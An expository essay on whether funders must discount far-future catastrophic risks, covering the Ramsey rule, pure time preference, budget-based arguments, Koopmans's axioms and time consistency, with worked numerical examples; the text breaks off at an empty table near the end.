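# Whether funding decisions must discount far-future catastrophic risks

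## What discounting is and what the claim says

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. Economists use it to compare projects whose effects fall in different years, and governments use it when deciding whether a flood barrier or a cut in carbon emissions is worth the money. When the effects are centuries away, the choice of discount rate alone can determine the answer, so discounting matters a great deal for catastrophes that may lie far in the future.

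Suppose a funder has enough money for one project now. It could work on a harm it expects in 10 years or on one that may come in 500. One claim is that the funder cannot avoid discounting. On this view, any process that divides present money among benefits at different future dates must give later periods less weight, whatever reasoning it uses, and the weights must fall exponentially, by the same fraction every year. The argument for this claim is called the black-box argument because it depends only on how the money ends up divided, not on the funder's reasoning.

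### Weights and rates

A discount function gives the weight of a benefit at each future date, relative to the same benefit now. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic and philosophical literature, defines the weight through an investment: how much would it be worth giving up today to gain one unit at a later date? If the answer is 0.4 units, the weight at that date is 0.4. The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the weight falls per year. When the rate is a constant r, the weight after t years is

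R(t) = exp(−rt)

where exp(−rt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. This is exponential discounting. If the rate changes from year to year, the product rt gives way to the running total of the yearly rates, and the weights can fall along many other curves. A funder could therefore give later periods less and less weight without discounting exponentially. The claim rules that out too, along with equal weights.

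Timothy Brennan, an economist writing in the magazine Resources in 1995, described discounting as compound interest in reverse. At 6 per cent, $100 grows to about $200 in twelve years and almost $34,000 in a hundred. Run backwards at the same rate, $34,000 a century from now is worth about $100 today. The formula gives these weights at three other rates:

| Rate per year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
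| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0067 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.0067 | 0.000000000014 |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a harm 500 years from now would have to be about 134 times as large as a harm 10 years from now to justify the same spending. At 5 per cent, it would have to be about 44 billion times as large. A funder who applied the 5 per cent rate to lives would choose to save one person 10 years from now over five times the world's present population 500 years from now.

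### Four reasons to count a later benefit for less

Pure time preference means giving less weight to well-being only because it comes later. If two headaches differ only in the year they occur, someone with a pure time preference minds the later one less.

Another reason to discount is that future recipients may be richer. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, accept that a pound now is better than a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound does less for a richer person. They deny that joy and pain lose value in this way. So this reason applies to money and goods, and a funder cannot simply apply it to a project that prevents deaths or suffering. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, also points out that time is only a proxy here for economic growth. Tarsney thinks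 a social discount rate is misleading for climate policy, whether its defenders justify it by growth or by pure time preference.

Money also earns a return. In Brennan's example, an environmental programme costs $100 today and brings $150 of benefits in twelve years, while other projects yield 6 per cent a year and would turn the same $100 into $200. People twelve years from now would be $50 better off if the money went to the other projects, and this comparison doesn't assume that they matter less than people today. Brennan therefore separates the question of how much the present should sacrifice for the future from the question of which use of a given sum would help the future most. The return on money is relevant to the second question but gives no reason to help less. It may favour investing the sum now and spending the proceeds on the distant harm later, but nobody can count on a 6 per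 cent return for 500 years, which would turn $100 into about $450 trillion.

Finally, the benefit may never arrive, for example because nobody is left to receive it. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, call this risk the least controversial part of the discount rate. They add that the only extinction risk the rate should include is the background risk, which the funder's choice doesn't change. If the project itself makes extinction less likely, that reduction is the benefit, and the funder should count everything that extinction would have destroyed.

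### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually bring pure time preference and growth together in one equation:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the yearly growth of consumption per head. η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. A 1 per cent rise in consumption makes a further pound worth about 1 per cent less if η is 1, and about 2 per cent less if η is 2.

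Greaves describes a way for people to find their own value of η. They consider taking money from someone with £50,000 and giving it to someone with £20,000, with some of it lost along the way, and decide how large the loss must be before the transfer stops being worthwhile. A threshold of 60 per cent implies an η of 1, and a threshold of 80 per cent implies an η of about 1.74.

In his review of the economics of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent for δ, 1 for η and 1.3 per cent for growth, which gives a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus used 1 per cent for δ, 2 for η and 2 per cent for growth, which gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 per cent. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to cut emissions almost entirely to this difference. A benefit a century from now has a weight of about 0.25 at Stern's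 rate and 0.0067 at Nordhaus's, about 37 times less.

Growth accounts for most of the discount rate in both calculations. Even without pure time preference, Nordhaus's rate would be 4 per cent. This is a problem for applying the rate to catastrophes, because the rule applies to small changes along a given path of consumption, and a catastrophe changes the path. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year and Stern's other values stayed the same, the rate would be 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 per cent, and an extra unit of consumption a century from now would count for about two and a half times as much as one today.

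Economists can mean different things by δ. Stern, for example, rejected pure time preference. As Mogensen explains in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent is an allowance for the yearly risk of human extinction.

### The dispute over pure time preference

The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) worked out how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed no discounting of later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination, though he also studied what follows if people do discount. His objection is based on impartiality, the idea that pain is no less bad because it happens in a later year.

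Greaves and colleagues consider a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, where the choice has no other effects. They think it is clear that you should save the two. A pure time preference of 1 per cent a year would reverse that answer, since the break-even rate over the 90-year gap is about 0.77 per cent.

The same authors cite an estimate that spending $20 billion on asteroid defence could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. On their deliberately cautious figure of 100 trillion expected future people, that would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If lives are discounted at 1 per cent a year and ten billion people live in each century, the whole future counts as about ten billion lives, even if humanity is sure to go on for ever.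 The cost then rises to around $4 million a life.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) attacked the social discount rate in a paper on energy policy, and most moral philosophers who have written on pure time preference side with him and Ramsey. Nordhaus attributed Stern's impartiality to the British utilitarian tradition, but Mogensen notes that John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic, rejected pure time preference just as firmly. The economist Tyler Cowen added another argument, which Greaves illustrates with an imaginary person, Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and everyone else would fare the same either way. Living later would be better for Sarah and worse for nobody, but a positive rate of pure time preference can rank it as the worse outcome.

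Mogensen makes the most careful case on the other side. He cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status, and he argues that the present generation may likewise care more about its children than about remote descendants. He calls this discounting for kinship. The obvious objection is that most people alive in any future year are unrelated to any given funder. Mogensen answers by taking the standpoint of everyone now living as a group, for whom the next generation are children and later generations are more distant kin.

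Parfit had two objections to using kinship in this way. The first was that special ties make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen replies that they do, because most people would see a much stronger reason not to divert a runaway trolley onto one person if that person were their own child. The second was that concern based on kinship would need a discount rate that declines over time. Mogensen disputes the force of this objection too, but it bears directly on the claim about funders, because discounting at a declining rate is not exponential.

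Beard and Kaczmarek defend greater concern for the present without relying on family ties. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts joined by a tunnel that rescuers can pass through in only one direction. Miners in the first shaft can get help only from people already there, whereas those in the second can get it from people in either shaft. So a rescuer in the first shaft should favour the miners there. Similarly, only people alive now can help others alive now. This argument is weak when applied to extinction because it depends on later helpers existing. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that their view weakens the case for reducing extinction risks.

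The other main defence of pure time preference is that people would have to make very large sacrifices without it. Ramsey's rule, which leaves out time preference, is that saving multiplied by the value of an extra pound should equal the gap between present enjoyment and the highest attainable. In his example, a family that has £500 a year and spends £200 gets an enjoyment of 3 out of a possible 8, and an extra pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit. Saving the other £300 therefore balances the gap of 5, so the family should save three-fifths of its income.

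The economist Kenneth Arrow, who saw a tension between people's habit of discounting and fairness to the future, calculated that under seemingly plausible assumptions impartiality between generations could require saving more than two-thirds of income. Greaves observes that this is harder to accept than a duty to help the poor, because growth would make the beneficiaries richer than the people making the sacrifice. But the figures depend heavily on how much extra consumption is assumed to benefit rich people. They fall if technical progress is faster or if η, the rate at which that benefit shrinks as people get richer, is higher. One can also hold that later well-being matters just as much as present well-being and deny that anyone has a duty to maximise the total.

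Ramsey was less strict about discounting in private. In an after-dinner talk some years before the paper, he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this "at compound discount is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report the explanation that the talk expressed his personal discount rate, while the paper was about the rate for society.

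The claim is that discounting is obligatory for funders. Mogensen treats it as a further question whether partiality towards nearer generations is obligatory or merely permissible. If it is only permissible, a funder who treats all generations alike makes no mistake, and pure time preference cannot show that funders must discount.

### Unknown odds and unknown dates

The examples so far have included probabilities. Economists speak of risk when the decision maker knows the probabilities, and the asteroid estimate is close enough to this for a funder to multiply probabilities by benefits. Under deep uncertainty, the decision maker cannot settle on one probability distribution or one model. Harm caused 500 years from now by a technology nobody has invented yet probably involves deep uncertainty.

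Multiplying chances by benefits is the standard method, but Greaves notes that it is most disputed under deep uncertainty. Similarly, Beard and Kaczmarek note that a funder that does not know the odds of extinction may discount by more than its best guess because it dislikes ambiguity, or by less because it cares most about choosing well for the futures in which people survive.

Not knowing when a catastrophe will come is also different from not knowing whether it will. If a disaster is certain, and equally likely to fall in year 10 or year 500, a discount rate of 5 per cent a year gives preventing it an average weight of about 0.30, nearly all of it from the early date. With no discounting, the weight is 1 whatever the date. If the disaster would instead fall in year 500 but has only an even chance of coming at all, the funder should halve the value of preventing it, and the same would be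 true for year 10 or year 5,000. This doubt makes the project worth less without creating a discount rate, because it does not grow with delay. Chance alone makes the weights fall over time only if the risk accumulates, which means that the world must face the danger again each year and the odds that anyone is still there to benefit must shrink as the years pass.

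## The argument that any allocation process must discount

No published work seems to set out the black-box argument under that name. The version below is a reconstruction, not any particular author's view.

1. A funder has a finite budget B and faces an endless series of future periods, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Each period gets a share of the budget. A share can be zero but not negative, and the shares together come to at most B.
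3. The shares must therefore tend to zero. However small a sum you pick, only a limited number of periods can get that much. If the budget is £1 million, at most 1,000 periods can get £1,000 each, and at most 100 million can get a penny.
4. A period that gets less money has less weight in the funder's decisions, whatever the funder's reasoning. So the funder gives later periods less weight.
5. The weights fall by the same fraction every period, so the funder discounts exponentially.

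The arithmetic correctly shows that the shares tend to zero. The rest of the argument wrongly assumes that a share of money measures concern and that shares can fall to zero in only one way.

### Other ways of falling to zero

If each period is a year, the funder could give year t a share proportional to 1/t². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the shares can be scaled to fit any budget. The table compares this rule with an exponential rule that gives the first year the same amount. Both rules spend £1 million in total.

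| Year | Share under the 1/t² rule | Share under the exponential rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £608,000 | £608,000 |
| 2 | £152,000 | £238,000 |
| 10 | £6,079 | £133 |
| 100 | £61 | far less than a penny |

Under the exponential rule, each share is about 61 per cent smaller than the one before. Under the 1/t² rule, the discount rate is about 2/t, which falls from 20 per cent a year in year 10 to 2 per cent in year 100 and 0.4 per cent in year 500, and continues towards zero. Both rules exhaust the same budget, so the budget doesn't require discounting to be exponential.

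Jamison and Jamison, in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*, separate how much a procedure discounts the future from how quickly it does so. They measure the amount as the inverse of the summed present value of one unit of benefit in every year. By that measure, the two rules in the table discount by the same amount and differ only in speed. An exponential rule sets both with a single parameter, which may be why it is easy to mistake an argument for discounting for an argument for exponential discounting.

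The budget rules out some patterns, such as shares proportional to 1/t, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it allows shares that fall only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/t^1.1.

The closest published argument to the black-box argument is in Farber's *From Here to Eternity*, a 2003 law article on environmental regulation. Farber concludes that some form of discounting is appropriate because society cannot divide finite resources equally among infinitely many periods. Farber also argues that the discounting must be exponential, but this conclusion relies on three assumptions: people are always willing to invest something for a future benefit, the value of a future period is the sum of its parts, and the relative appeal of permanent and temporary solutions stays the same.

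The assumption about permanent and temporary solutions is enough to produce exponential discounting. Suppose a permanent fix is always worth 20 times as much as a one-year fix that begins at the same time. The first year then accounts for a twentieth of the permanent fix's value, so a permanent fix that begins a year later is worth 5 per cent less. The same reasoning applies to every later year, so each year gets 5 per cent less weight than the year before, for ever.

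The ratio need not stay at 20. With 1/t² weights, a permanent fix is worth about 1.6 one-year fixes if both begin in year 1, and about 100 if both begin in year 100. A funder may well think that permanence matters more for fixes that begin later, and a finite budget is no reason to reject that view. The usual objection is about consistency over time, because such a funder will want to revise its plans as the years pass.

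### Equal shares and late shares

The shares don't have to fall from the start, either. A funder with £1 million could give £1,000 to each of the first 900 years and spread the remaining £100,000 over all later years in shrinking amounts. It could also give nothing to the first 499 years and half the budget to year 500. Any division among the first 500 years is possible as long as later shares eventually shrink. The black-box argument therefore restricts only the infinitely long tail, for which no actual funder has plans, and has no bearing on a choice between a harm 10 years away and one 500 years away.

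The restriction does not apply if the number of periods is finite. A funder who expects 10,000 more years can allocate £100 to each year from a budget of £1 million. Infinite horizons also raise other problems for impartiality, as the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued about endless streams of well-being. But Hammond and Stern (2020) derive an objective that gives equal weight to everyone's well-being in a finite population.

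Nobody knows when the last period will be, so a funder may give less to a year that people may not live to see. The lower share is then due to that risk, not to the size of the budget.

Equal shares can also become uselessly small. £1 million divided among a billion years is a tenth of a penny a year. A sensible funder would give useful amounts to some periods and nothing to the others. This is still not exponential discounting, because exponential weights shrink for ever without reaching zero.

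### One payment, many periods

The argument also assumes that future recipients each need their own money. This is roughly right for a fund that pays for school meals every year, but wrong for many projects that reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a danger has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone in any given year, and £1 million would remove it permanently. If there are no other dangers, removing it raises the chance that anyone is alive in year 10 by about 1 percentage point, and the chance that anyone is alive in year 500 by about 39 points. No share of the £1 million can sensibly be assigned to year 500, because the funder never divided the money among years. An observer who recorded the whole sum as spending on the year of payment would conclude that the funder cared only about the present.

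For some choices of this kind, the discount function makes no difference. *Robust longterm comparisons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a gamble that either multiplies all future well-being by some factor or ends in extinction. In the essay, the gamble breaks even when its expected value equals the value of carrying on as before. If the factor is 2, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of success is above one half. The value of the future cancels because it appears on both sides of the comparison, so a steep discounter and someone who doesn't discount at all get the same answer.

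This works only when the choice scales the whole future up or down. A funder that compares a lasting benefit with a cost today still needs weights. If it gives equal weight to endlessly many periods, one unit of benefit a year for ever and two units a year for ever both have infinite value, so it can't use the totals to rank them. Weights that add up to a finite total would solve that problem, but they don't have to be exponential, since 1/t² weights also have a finite total.

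### Why spending does not reveal values

Even where a funder really does divide money among periods, the division is poor evidence of how much it cares about each one. Suppose the benefit a period gets from money is logarithmic. An extra pound then does half as much good in a period that already has twice the money. Let wₜ be the weight the funder gives to period t, and pₜ the probability that anyone is there to benefit. The funder chooses the shares sₜ to maximise

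Σ wₜ pₜ log(sₜ)

subject to the budget. At the best division, an extra pound does the same expected good wherever it goes, so wₜpₜ/sₜ is the same for every period. Each share is therefore proportional to wₜ × pₜ.

An observer who sees only a funder's spending shares can infer the product of how much the funder cares about a period and how likely they think it is to exist, but can't separate the two. Suppose Anna and Ben each have £900,000 to divide between a near period and a far one. Anna is certain that both will exist but cares half as much about the far one. Ben cares equally about both but thinks the far one has only an even chance of existing. Both spend £600,000 on the near period and £300,000 on the far one. Their values differ, however, and new evidence about survival would change Ben's spending in a way that values like Anna's couldn't explain.

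Investment returns make the inference harder still. Samida and Weisbach (2007), in *Paretian Intergenerational Discounting*, discuss an example from the law professor Richard Revesz, in which two generations live for fifty years each and share 100 units of resources. Revesz takes equal treatment to mean 50 units each. Samida and Weisbach point out that if the second generation's 50 units earn 3 per cent a year until that generation is born, they will grow to about 220. They prefer a split of roughly 80 to 20, which lets both generations consume about 80.

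The claim that giving the generations equal weight requires the 80/20 split is too strong, because funders who weight them equally can still favor different splits. The 80/20 split follows if the funder wants both generations to end up equally well off. If the funder instead adds up well-being and benefits are logarithmic, the best split is 50/50, even though the later generation ends up much richer. The best split also depends on η from the Ramsey rule. If η is 2, the later generation should get about 32 units of present money, and if η is 0.5, about 81.

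### The splurge that never comes

Another argument for compulsory discounting is that without it, a funder could put off spending for ever. Suppose a fund earns 5 per cent a year, the funder gives every date equal weight, and a pound does as much good later as now. Spending £100 today is then worse than spending £105 next year. The same reasoning applies every year, so the funder never spends anything, which is the worst plan available. Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Rendall quotes the phrase in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* before attacking the argument.

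This is a better argument for exponential discounting than the finite budget is, because 1/t² weights don't resolve the paradox. At a return of 5 per cent, they make waiting unattractive for about the first 41 years, but after that the fund grows faster than the weights fall. If the return stays at 5 per cent for ever, only weights that eventually fall about as fast as the fund grows, which means exponentially or faster, can stop the postponement.

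The argument's weak point is its assumption that the return lasts "for ever", since nobody can count on such a return for centuries. Rendall doubts that people today would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. Rendall thinks present generations can help distant ones by leaving them cultural legacies and an unspoiled planet, but not much through material investment. Once returns fall far enough, waiting is no longer worthwhile, so there is a best date to spend.

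Rendall also argues that a moral rule must be one that every generation in a similar position could follow. If it were right for the present generation to invest nearly all its income, it would be right for the next one too, and everyone would stay poor forever, which no plausible theory could require. This is a good reason to reject endless saving, but it doesn't determine when a funder should stop. Rendall's practical answer is to ensure that each generation has a decent standard of living, while accepting that in theory it could be best for people to impoverish themselves for small benefits to richer successors.

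A version about saving lives has long been familiar in health economics. Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, consider analysts who discount a programme's costs but not the lives it saves. Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 100 lives whenever it runs, and money earns 5 per cent a year. If it runs today, it costs £10,000 per life. If it runs in ten years, the funder needs to set aside only about £614,000 now, or £6,139 per life. If it runs in a hundred years, the funder needs only about £76 per life, so delay always makes the programme look better.

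Suppose the analyst also discounts lives at 5 per cent. The cost per discounted life is then £10,000 whenever the programme runs, so delaying it brings no gain. Keeler and Cretin take this as a compelling reason to use the same rate for lives and money.

But they add the condition that the ability to save lives must not diminish too quickly. If the cost of saving a life rose by 7 per cent a year, £1 million invested for ten years would save only about 83 people. The condition is especially doubtful for catastrophes, because prevention has to come before the event. If there is a 6 per cent chance each year that the disaster strikes before the funder acts, a 5 per cent return doesn't justify waiting, even if lives are not discounted.

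A funder might also accept part of the supposedly absurd conclusion. After a century at 5 per cent, £1 million would become enough to save about 13,150 people. If that opportunity were real and the money safe, it might not be absurd to save 13,150 people later rather than 100 now. It would be absurd to repeat the reasoning forever, but a deadline or a falling return is enough to prevent that. Discounting lives at 5 per cent in this example accounts for what the money could do if the funder waited, and doesn't imply that later people matter less.

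### Better uses for the money

Samida and Weisbach base their whole case on alternative uses of money. They assume that future lives count as much as present ones and take no position on impatience. Their main example is a project that costs $1 million now and provides $100 million in a hundred years, a return of about 4.7 per cent a year. If the market return is 5 per cent, $1 million would grow to about $131.5 million in that time. The present generation could invest the full million and give later people $31.5 million more than the project would. Or it could invest about $760,000, keep the rest of the million and still give them $100 million.

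Either way, one generation is better off and none is worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Samida and Weisbach conclude that any moral theory that favors such improvements requires discounting costs and benefits at the return on capital. They add that future people, if asked, would prefer the investment to the project.

The economist Robert Lind objected that nobody knows how to keep a fund intact for 200 years, because any generation along the way can spend it. Samida and Weisbach reply that later generations can also undo a project, by burning the oil conserved for them or releasing the carbon that someone paid to keep out of the air. Lind therefore needs to show that the project is safer than the fund, and Samida and Weisbach say that such claims hold only case by case.

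That reply is fair, but the difference in safety doesn't need to be large. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody empties the fund, its expected value after a century drops from $131.5 million to about $48 million, and deflecting the asteroid, which nobody can undo, is the better choice.

It is also unclear whether anyone will actually make the investment. Sunstein and Rowell, writing in the same issue of the law review, note that no mechanism exists to enforce bargains between generations. Samida and Weisbach answer that the present generation already leaves an enormous legacy and can make it larger or smaller to offset a project's effects. They concede that this is hard when the people who would benefit are future foreigners, because foreign aid is a clumsy way to reach them. From any one country's point of view, most of the people who would benefit from preventing a global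 catastrophe are future foreigners.

Parfit argued that some benefits, such as the enjoyment of open countryside, can't earn interest, so there is no reason to give next decade's enjoyment less weight. Broome's *Discounting the Future* (1994) similarly distinguished discounting well-being from discounting commodities. Broome thought discounting was justified for most commodities because productive capital makes them cheaper over time, but that scarce things like countryside do not get cheaper. Samida and Weisbach reply that the price of countryside will then rise relative to other goods. If it rises at the discount rate, the two effects cancel and countryside has the same weight at every date.

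The same can happen with lives. Samida and Weisbach say that an analyst should use a higher money value for a future life if people will be richer and willing to pay more for safety. If that value grows at the discount rate, saving a life in 500 years has the same present value as saving one today. Their argument therefore gives a rate for converting money between dates, but the weight of a distant life also depends on the money value it is given. Kysar, in *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, a response in the same law review, complains that the exponential discount factor settles questions of fairness between generations before the analysis begins. This is a reasonable complaint about analysts who apply the factor without adjusting the money values of future lives.

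Samida and Weisbach also think that the familiar examples in which discounting shrinks the value of distant disasters to almost nothing use rates that are impossible in the long run. An investment that grew faster than the economy for long enough would be worth more than everything in the world. They therefore say that the long-run discount rate should be no higher than the economy's expected growth rate. At that maximum rate, a cost of 1 per cent of the future economy is equivalent to 1 per cent of today's economy.

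If the discount rate equals the growth rate, losing a whole year's output 500 years from now has the same present value as losing a whole year's output today. The two rates cancel, however high they are. A funder could therefore accept the whole Pareto argument and still have strong reasons to prevent a distant collapse.

Extinction raises a more basic difficulty. If the $1 million would have prevented extinction, then investing it instead leaves $131.5 million and nobody alive to collect it. The claim that future people would prefer the fund is then false, because those people will exist only if somebody pays for the project.

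### The forum debate

A similar argument about money and concern continued for several years in posts and comments now on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post against discount rates on 21 January 2008. According to MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, its message is that people shouldn't care less about the future than about the present. Yudkowsky objected to pure time preference, but accepted allowing for better investments or for the chance that a disaster wipes out the people one hopes to help. With a pure time preference of 5 per cent a year, it would have been worth sacrificing more than a billion people in 2008 to save one person from being burned at the stake in 1600.

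The economist Robin Hanson replied with a post in favour of discount rates. One reader took him to mean that people today know little about what later people will need, and may do better to pass on resources and let them decide. This is close to Samida and Weisbach's argument, and it does not refute Yudkowsky's main point, since someone can invest for later people precisely because those people matter as much as anyone else.

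In *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011), PhilGoetz argued that rational people who discount in the standard way should be almost indifferent to the distant future. He imagined a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light. After t years it has reached a number of stars roughly proportional to t², and its well-being is proportional to that number. He assumed that the weight on well-being halves every ten years, based on investment returns. The value of the whole future is then proportional to the area under the curve t² × 2^(−t/10), which is about 6,006.

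PhilGoetz wrote that the first ten years account for 5,805 of this, leaving only 3.3 per cent for everything afterwards. He reversed the two parts. The first ten years account for about 200, or 3.3 per cent, and the later years account for 5,805. The civilisation starts with very few stars, so most of the value comes after it has grown.

His conclusion still holds on a longer timescale. About 97 per cent of the value falls within the first century, and less than a trillionth comes after year 500, because an exponential decline eventually outweighs growth proportional to t². But if the weights fell as 1/t² instead, they would cancel out the growth, each year would count about the same, and nearly all the value would lie in the distant future.

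Several readers took the result as a reason to reject exponential discounting, not to stop caring about the future. PhilGoetz answered that any other kind of discounting is inconsistent, and that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute the mathematics. One reader asked how economic growth could reveal a discount rate for well-being. Someone replied that it could if well-being were proportional to money, but called that a bad assumption.

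The most useful comment in the thread offered two explanations of why investors use market rates to compare gains at different dates. They may value things less the later they come, at a rate that happens to match the market. Or they may want money to buy something good in the distant future, and use market rates because a pound now can grow into more pounds later. Both kinds of investor would make the same trades in the near term, so an observer can't tell from the trades which explanation is right. The commenter found neither quite plausible but thought the second came closer. Someone saving to build a hospital in fifty years would refuse to lend the money at zero interest even if they cared about its patients as much as patients today.

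## What the axioms of choice over time require

PhilGoetz replied that any other kind of discounting is inconsistent, a view many economists have held since the 1950s. This view comes from theorems about how a rational person ranks benefits at different dates. The theorems are sound, so the dispute is about whether a funder has to accept their assumptions.

### Where the exponential form came from

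The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard model in 1937. In it, a person values a stream of benefits x₀, x₁, x₂, … at

u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …

Here u(x) is the good a benefit does in the year it arrives, and δ is the discount factor, the weight of each year relative to the year before. (The δ in the Ramsey rule was a rate.) If δ is 0.95, each year counts for 5 per cent less than the last. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* traces how this formula became a standard of rationality. Samuelson's only argument for it was convenience, and he denied that it had any bearing on ethical judgments about policy.

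The economist Robert Strotz gave the formula stronger support in 1955. He asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. Suppose the weight of a benefit depends only on how far away it is, so that a benefit τ years ahead always has the weight D(τ). Seen from today, the weight of year 11 relative to year 10 is D(11)/D(10). Ten years later, the same two years are one year away and no years away, and the ratio is D(1)/D(0). Someone who still trades off the two years in the same way must have D(11)/D(10) = D(1)/D(0). This is true of every pair of neighbouring years, so the ratio is always the same number δ. Since D(0) is 1, D(1) is δ, D(2) is δ × δ, and in general

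D(τ) = δ^τ = exp(−rτ), where r = −ln δ

If δ is 1, the rate r is zero and every year has equal weight. Strotz's argument therefore permits a funder not to discount at all.

Tjalling Koopmans went further in 1960. He assumed that a single numerical score ranks all endless streams of benefits, and imposed conditions on the ranking. In the table, x and y are whole streams, a, b, c and d are benefits in single years, and (a, x) is the stream that starts with a and continues with x. The sign ≽ means "at least as good as", and ≻ means "better than".

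| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | The first year can make a difference | (a, x) ≻ (b, x) for some a, b and x |
| Independence | Trade-offs between the first two years don't depend on later years | (a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) ⇔ (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y) |
| Stationarity | Adding the same first year to two streams doesn't change their order | (a, x) ≽ (a, y) ⇔ x ≽ y |
| Continuity | Tiny changes, even in every year, don't overturn a strict ranking | x ≻ y ⇒ x′ ≻ y′ if x′ and y′ are close enough to x and y in all years |
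| Boundedness | There is a best stream and a worst one | best ≽ x ≽ worst, for every x |

Independence allows the score to be a sum of weighted yearly terms, and stationarity makes the ratio between successive weights a constant, δ. Continuity then requires δ to be less than 1. If δ were 1, all years would have equal weight, and a tiny gain in every year would add up to an infinite total that could outweigh any finite loss.

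Koopmans's theorem is the best support that economics offers for the claim that funders must discount far-future catastrophic risks, because it implies both that later benefits get less weight and that the weights fall exponentially. But accepting continuity, one of the theorem's axioms, already amounts to assuming much of this conclusion. If one unit of benefit this year is better than nothing, continuity implies that it is also better than some tiny benefit every year forever. Anyone who cares equally about all generations would prefer the tiny yearly benefit, since it eventually adds up to more than one unit.

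Independence can also be doubted. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* calls Koopmans's conditions seemingly compelling but objects that discounting leads to hard-to-justify outcomes. It keeps his general framework and adds a mild fairness requirement that a sacrifice by a better-off present for a permanently worse-off future not count as making things worse. A funder who accepts this requirement can't treat the trade-off between this year and next as independent of how well off people will be later.

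### Stationarity, invariance and consistency

Strotz's argument is about changing one's mind, while Koopmans's stationarity is about preferences at a single moment. Many later writers treated the two as one idea. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated them by adding a condition that economists had usually left unstated.

Write (x, t) ∼ₙ (y, s) when someone judging in year n finds benefit x in year t exactly as good as benefit y in year s. The conditions, for any delay of k years, are:

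- **Stationarity:** (x, t) ∼ₙ (y, s) ⇔ (x, t+k) ∼ₙ (y, s+k). Moving both benefits later by the same amount makes no difference, judged today.
- **Time invariance:** (x, t) ∼ₙ (y, s) ⇔ (x, t+k) ∼ₙ₊ₖ (y, s+k). Moving the benefits and the moment of judgment together makes no difference, so the calendar date is irrelevant.
- **Time consistency:** (x, t) ∼ₙ (y, s) ⇔ (x, t) ∼ₙ₊ₖ (y, s). Moving only the moment of judgment makes no difference, so the person keeps to the earlier plan.

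Any two of invariance, consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose invariance and consistency hold, and (x, t) ∼ₙ (y, s). By invariance, (x, t+k) ∼ₙ₊ₖ (y, s+k). By consistency, the person makes the same judgment in year n, so (x, t+k) ∼ₙ (y, s+k), as stationarity requires. The other two proofs are just as short.

Someone whose discount rate isn't constant must therefore give up either invariance or consistency, but can choose which. Critics who call such a person inconsistent usually assume invariance.

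Halevy tested how often the conditions are met together among first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and faced the same choice with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 56 kept exactly to their earlier choice, and 15 of those 56 had non-stationary preferences. Of the 61 who changed their minds, 25 had stationary preferences.

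Most experiments on discounting question people only once, so they measure stationarity. A researcher who used such answers to predict which of Halevy's 117 students would abandon a plan would have been wrong about 40 of them. Choices about $100 over a few weeks are weak evidence about how a foundation should plan for centuries, but they show that having a varying discount rate is not the same as abandoning a plan.

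### A reversal and how to avoid it

Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose a funder gives a benefit τ years away the weight 1/(1 + 0.1τ). The funder can pay for either an early project that saves 100 people in year 10 or a late project that saves 130 people in year 15.

In year 0, the weights are 0.5 for year 10 and 0.4 for year 15. The early project scores 50 and the late one 52, so the funder plans to pay for the late one. In year 10, the early project would save people immediately, so it scores 100. The late one is still five years away, so its weight is 1/1.5 and its score is about 87. The funder now prefers the early project, although only the date has changed. The preference switches between years 3 and 4.

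Now suppose the funder sets the same weights in year 0 but ties them to calendar dates, so year 10 always has a weight of 0.5 and year 15 a weight of 0.4. In year 10, the late project's people still count 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as much as the early project's.

| Date of judgment | How the funder measures the weights | Early project | Late project | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
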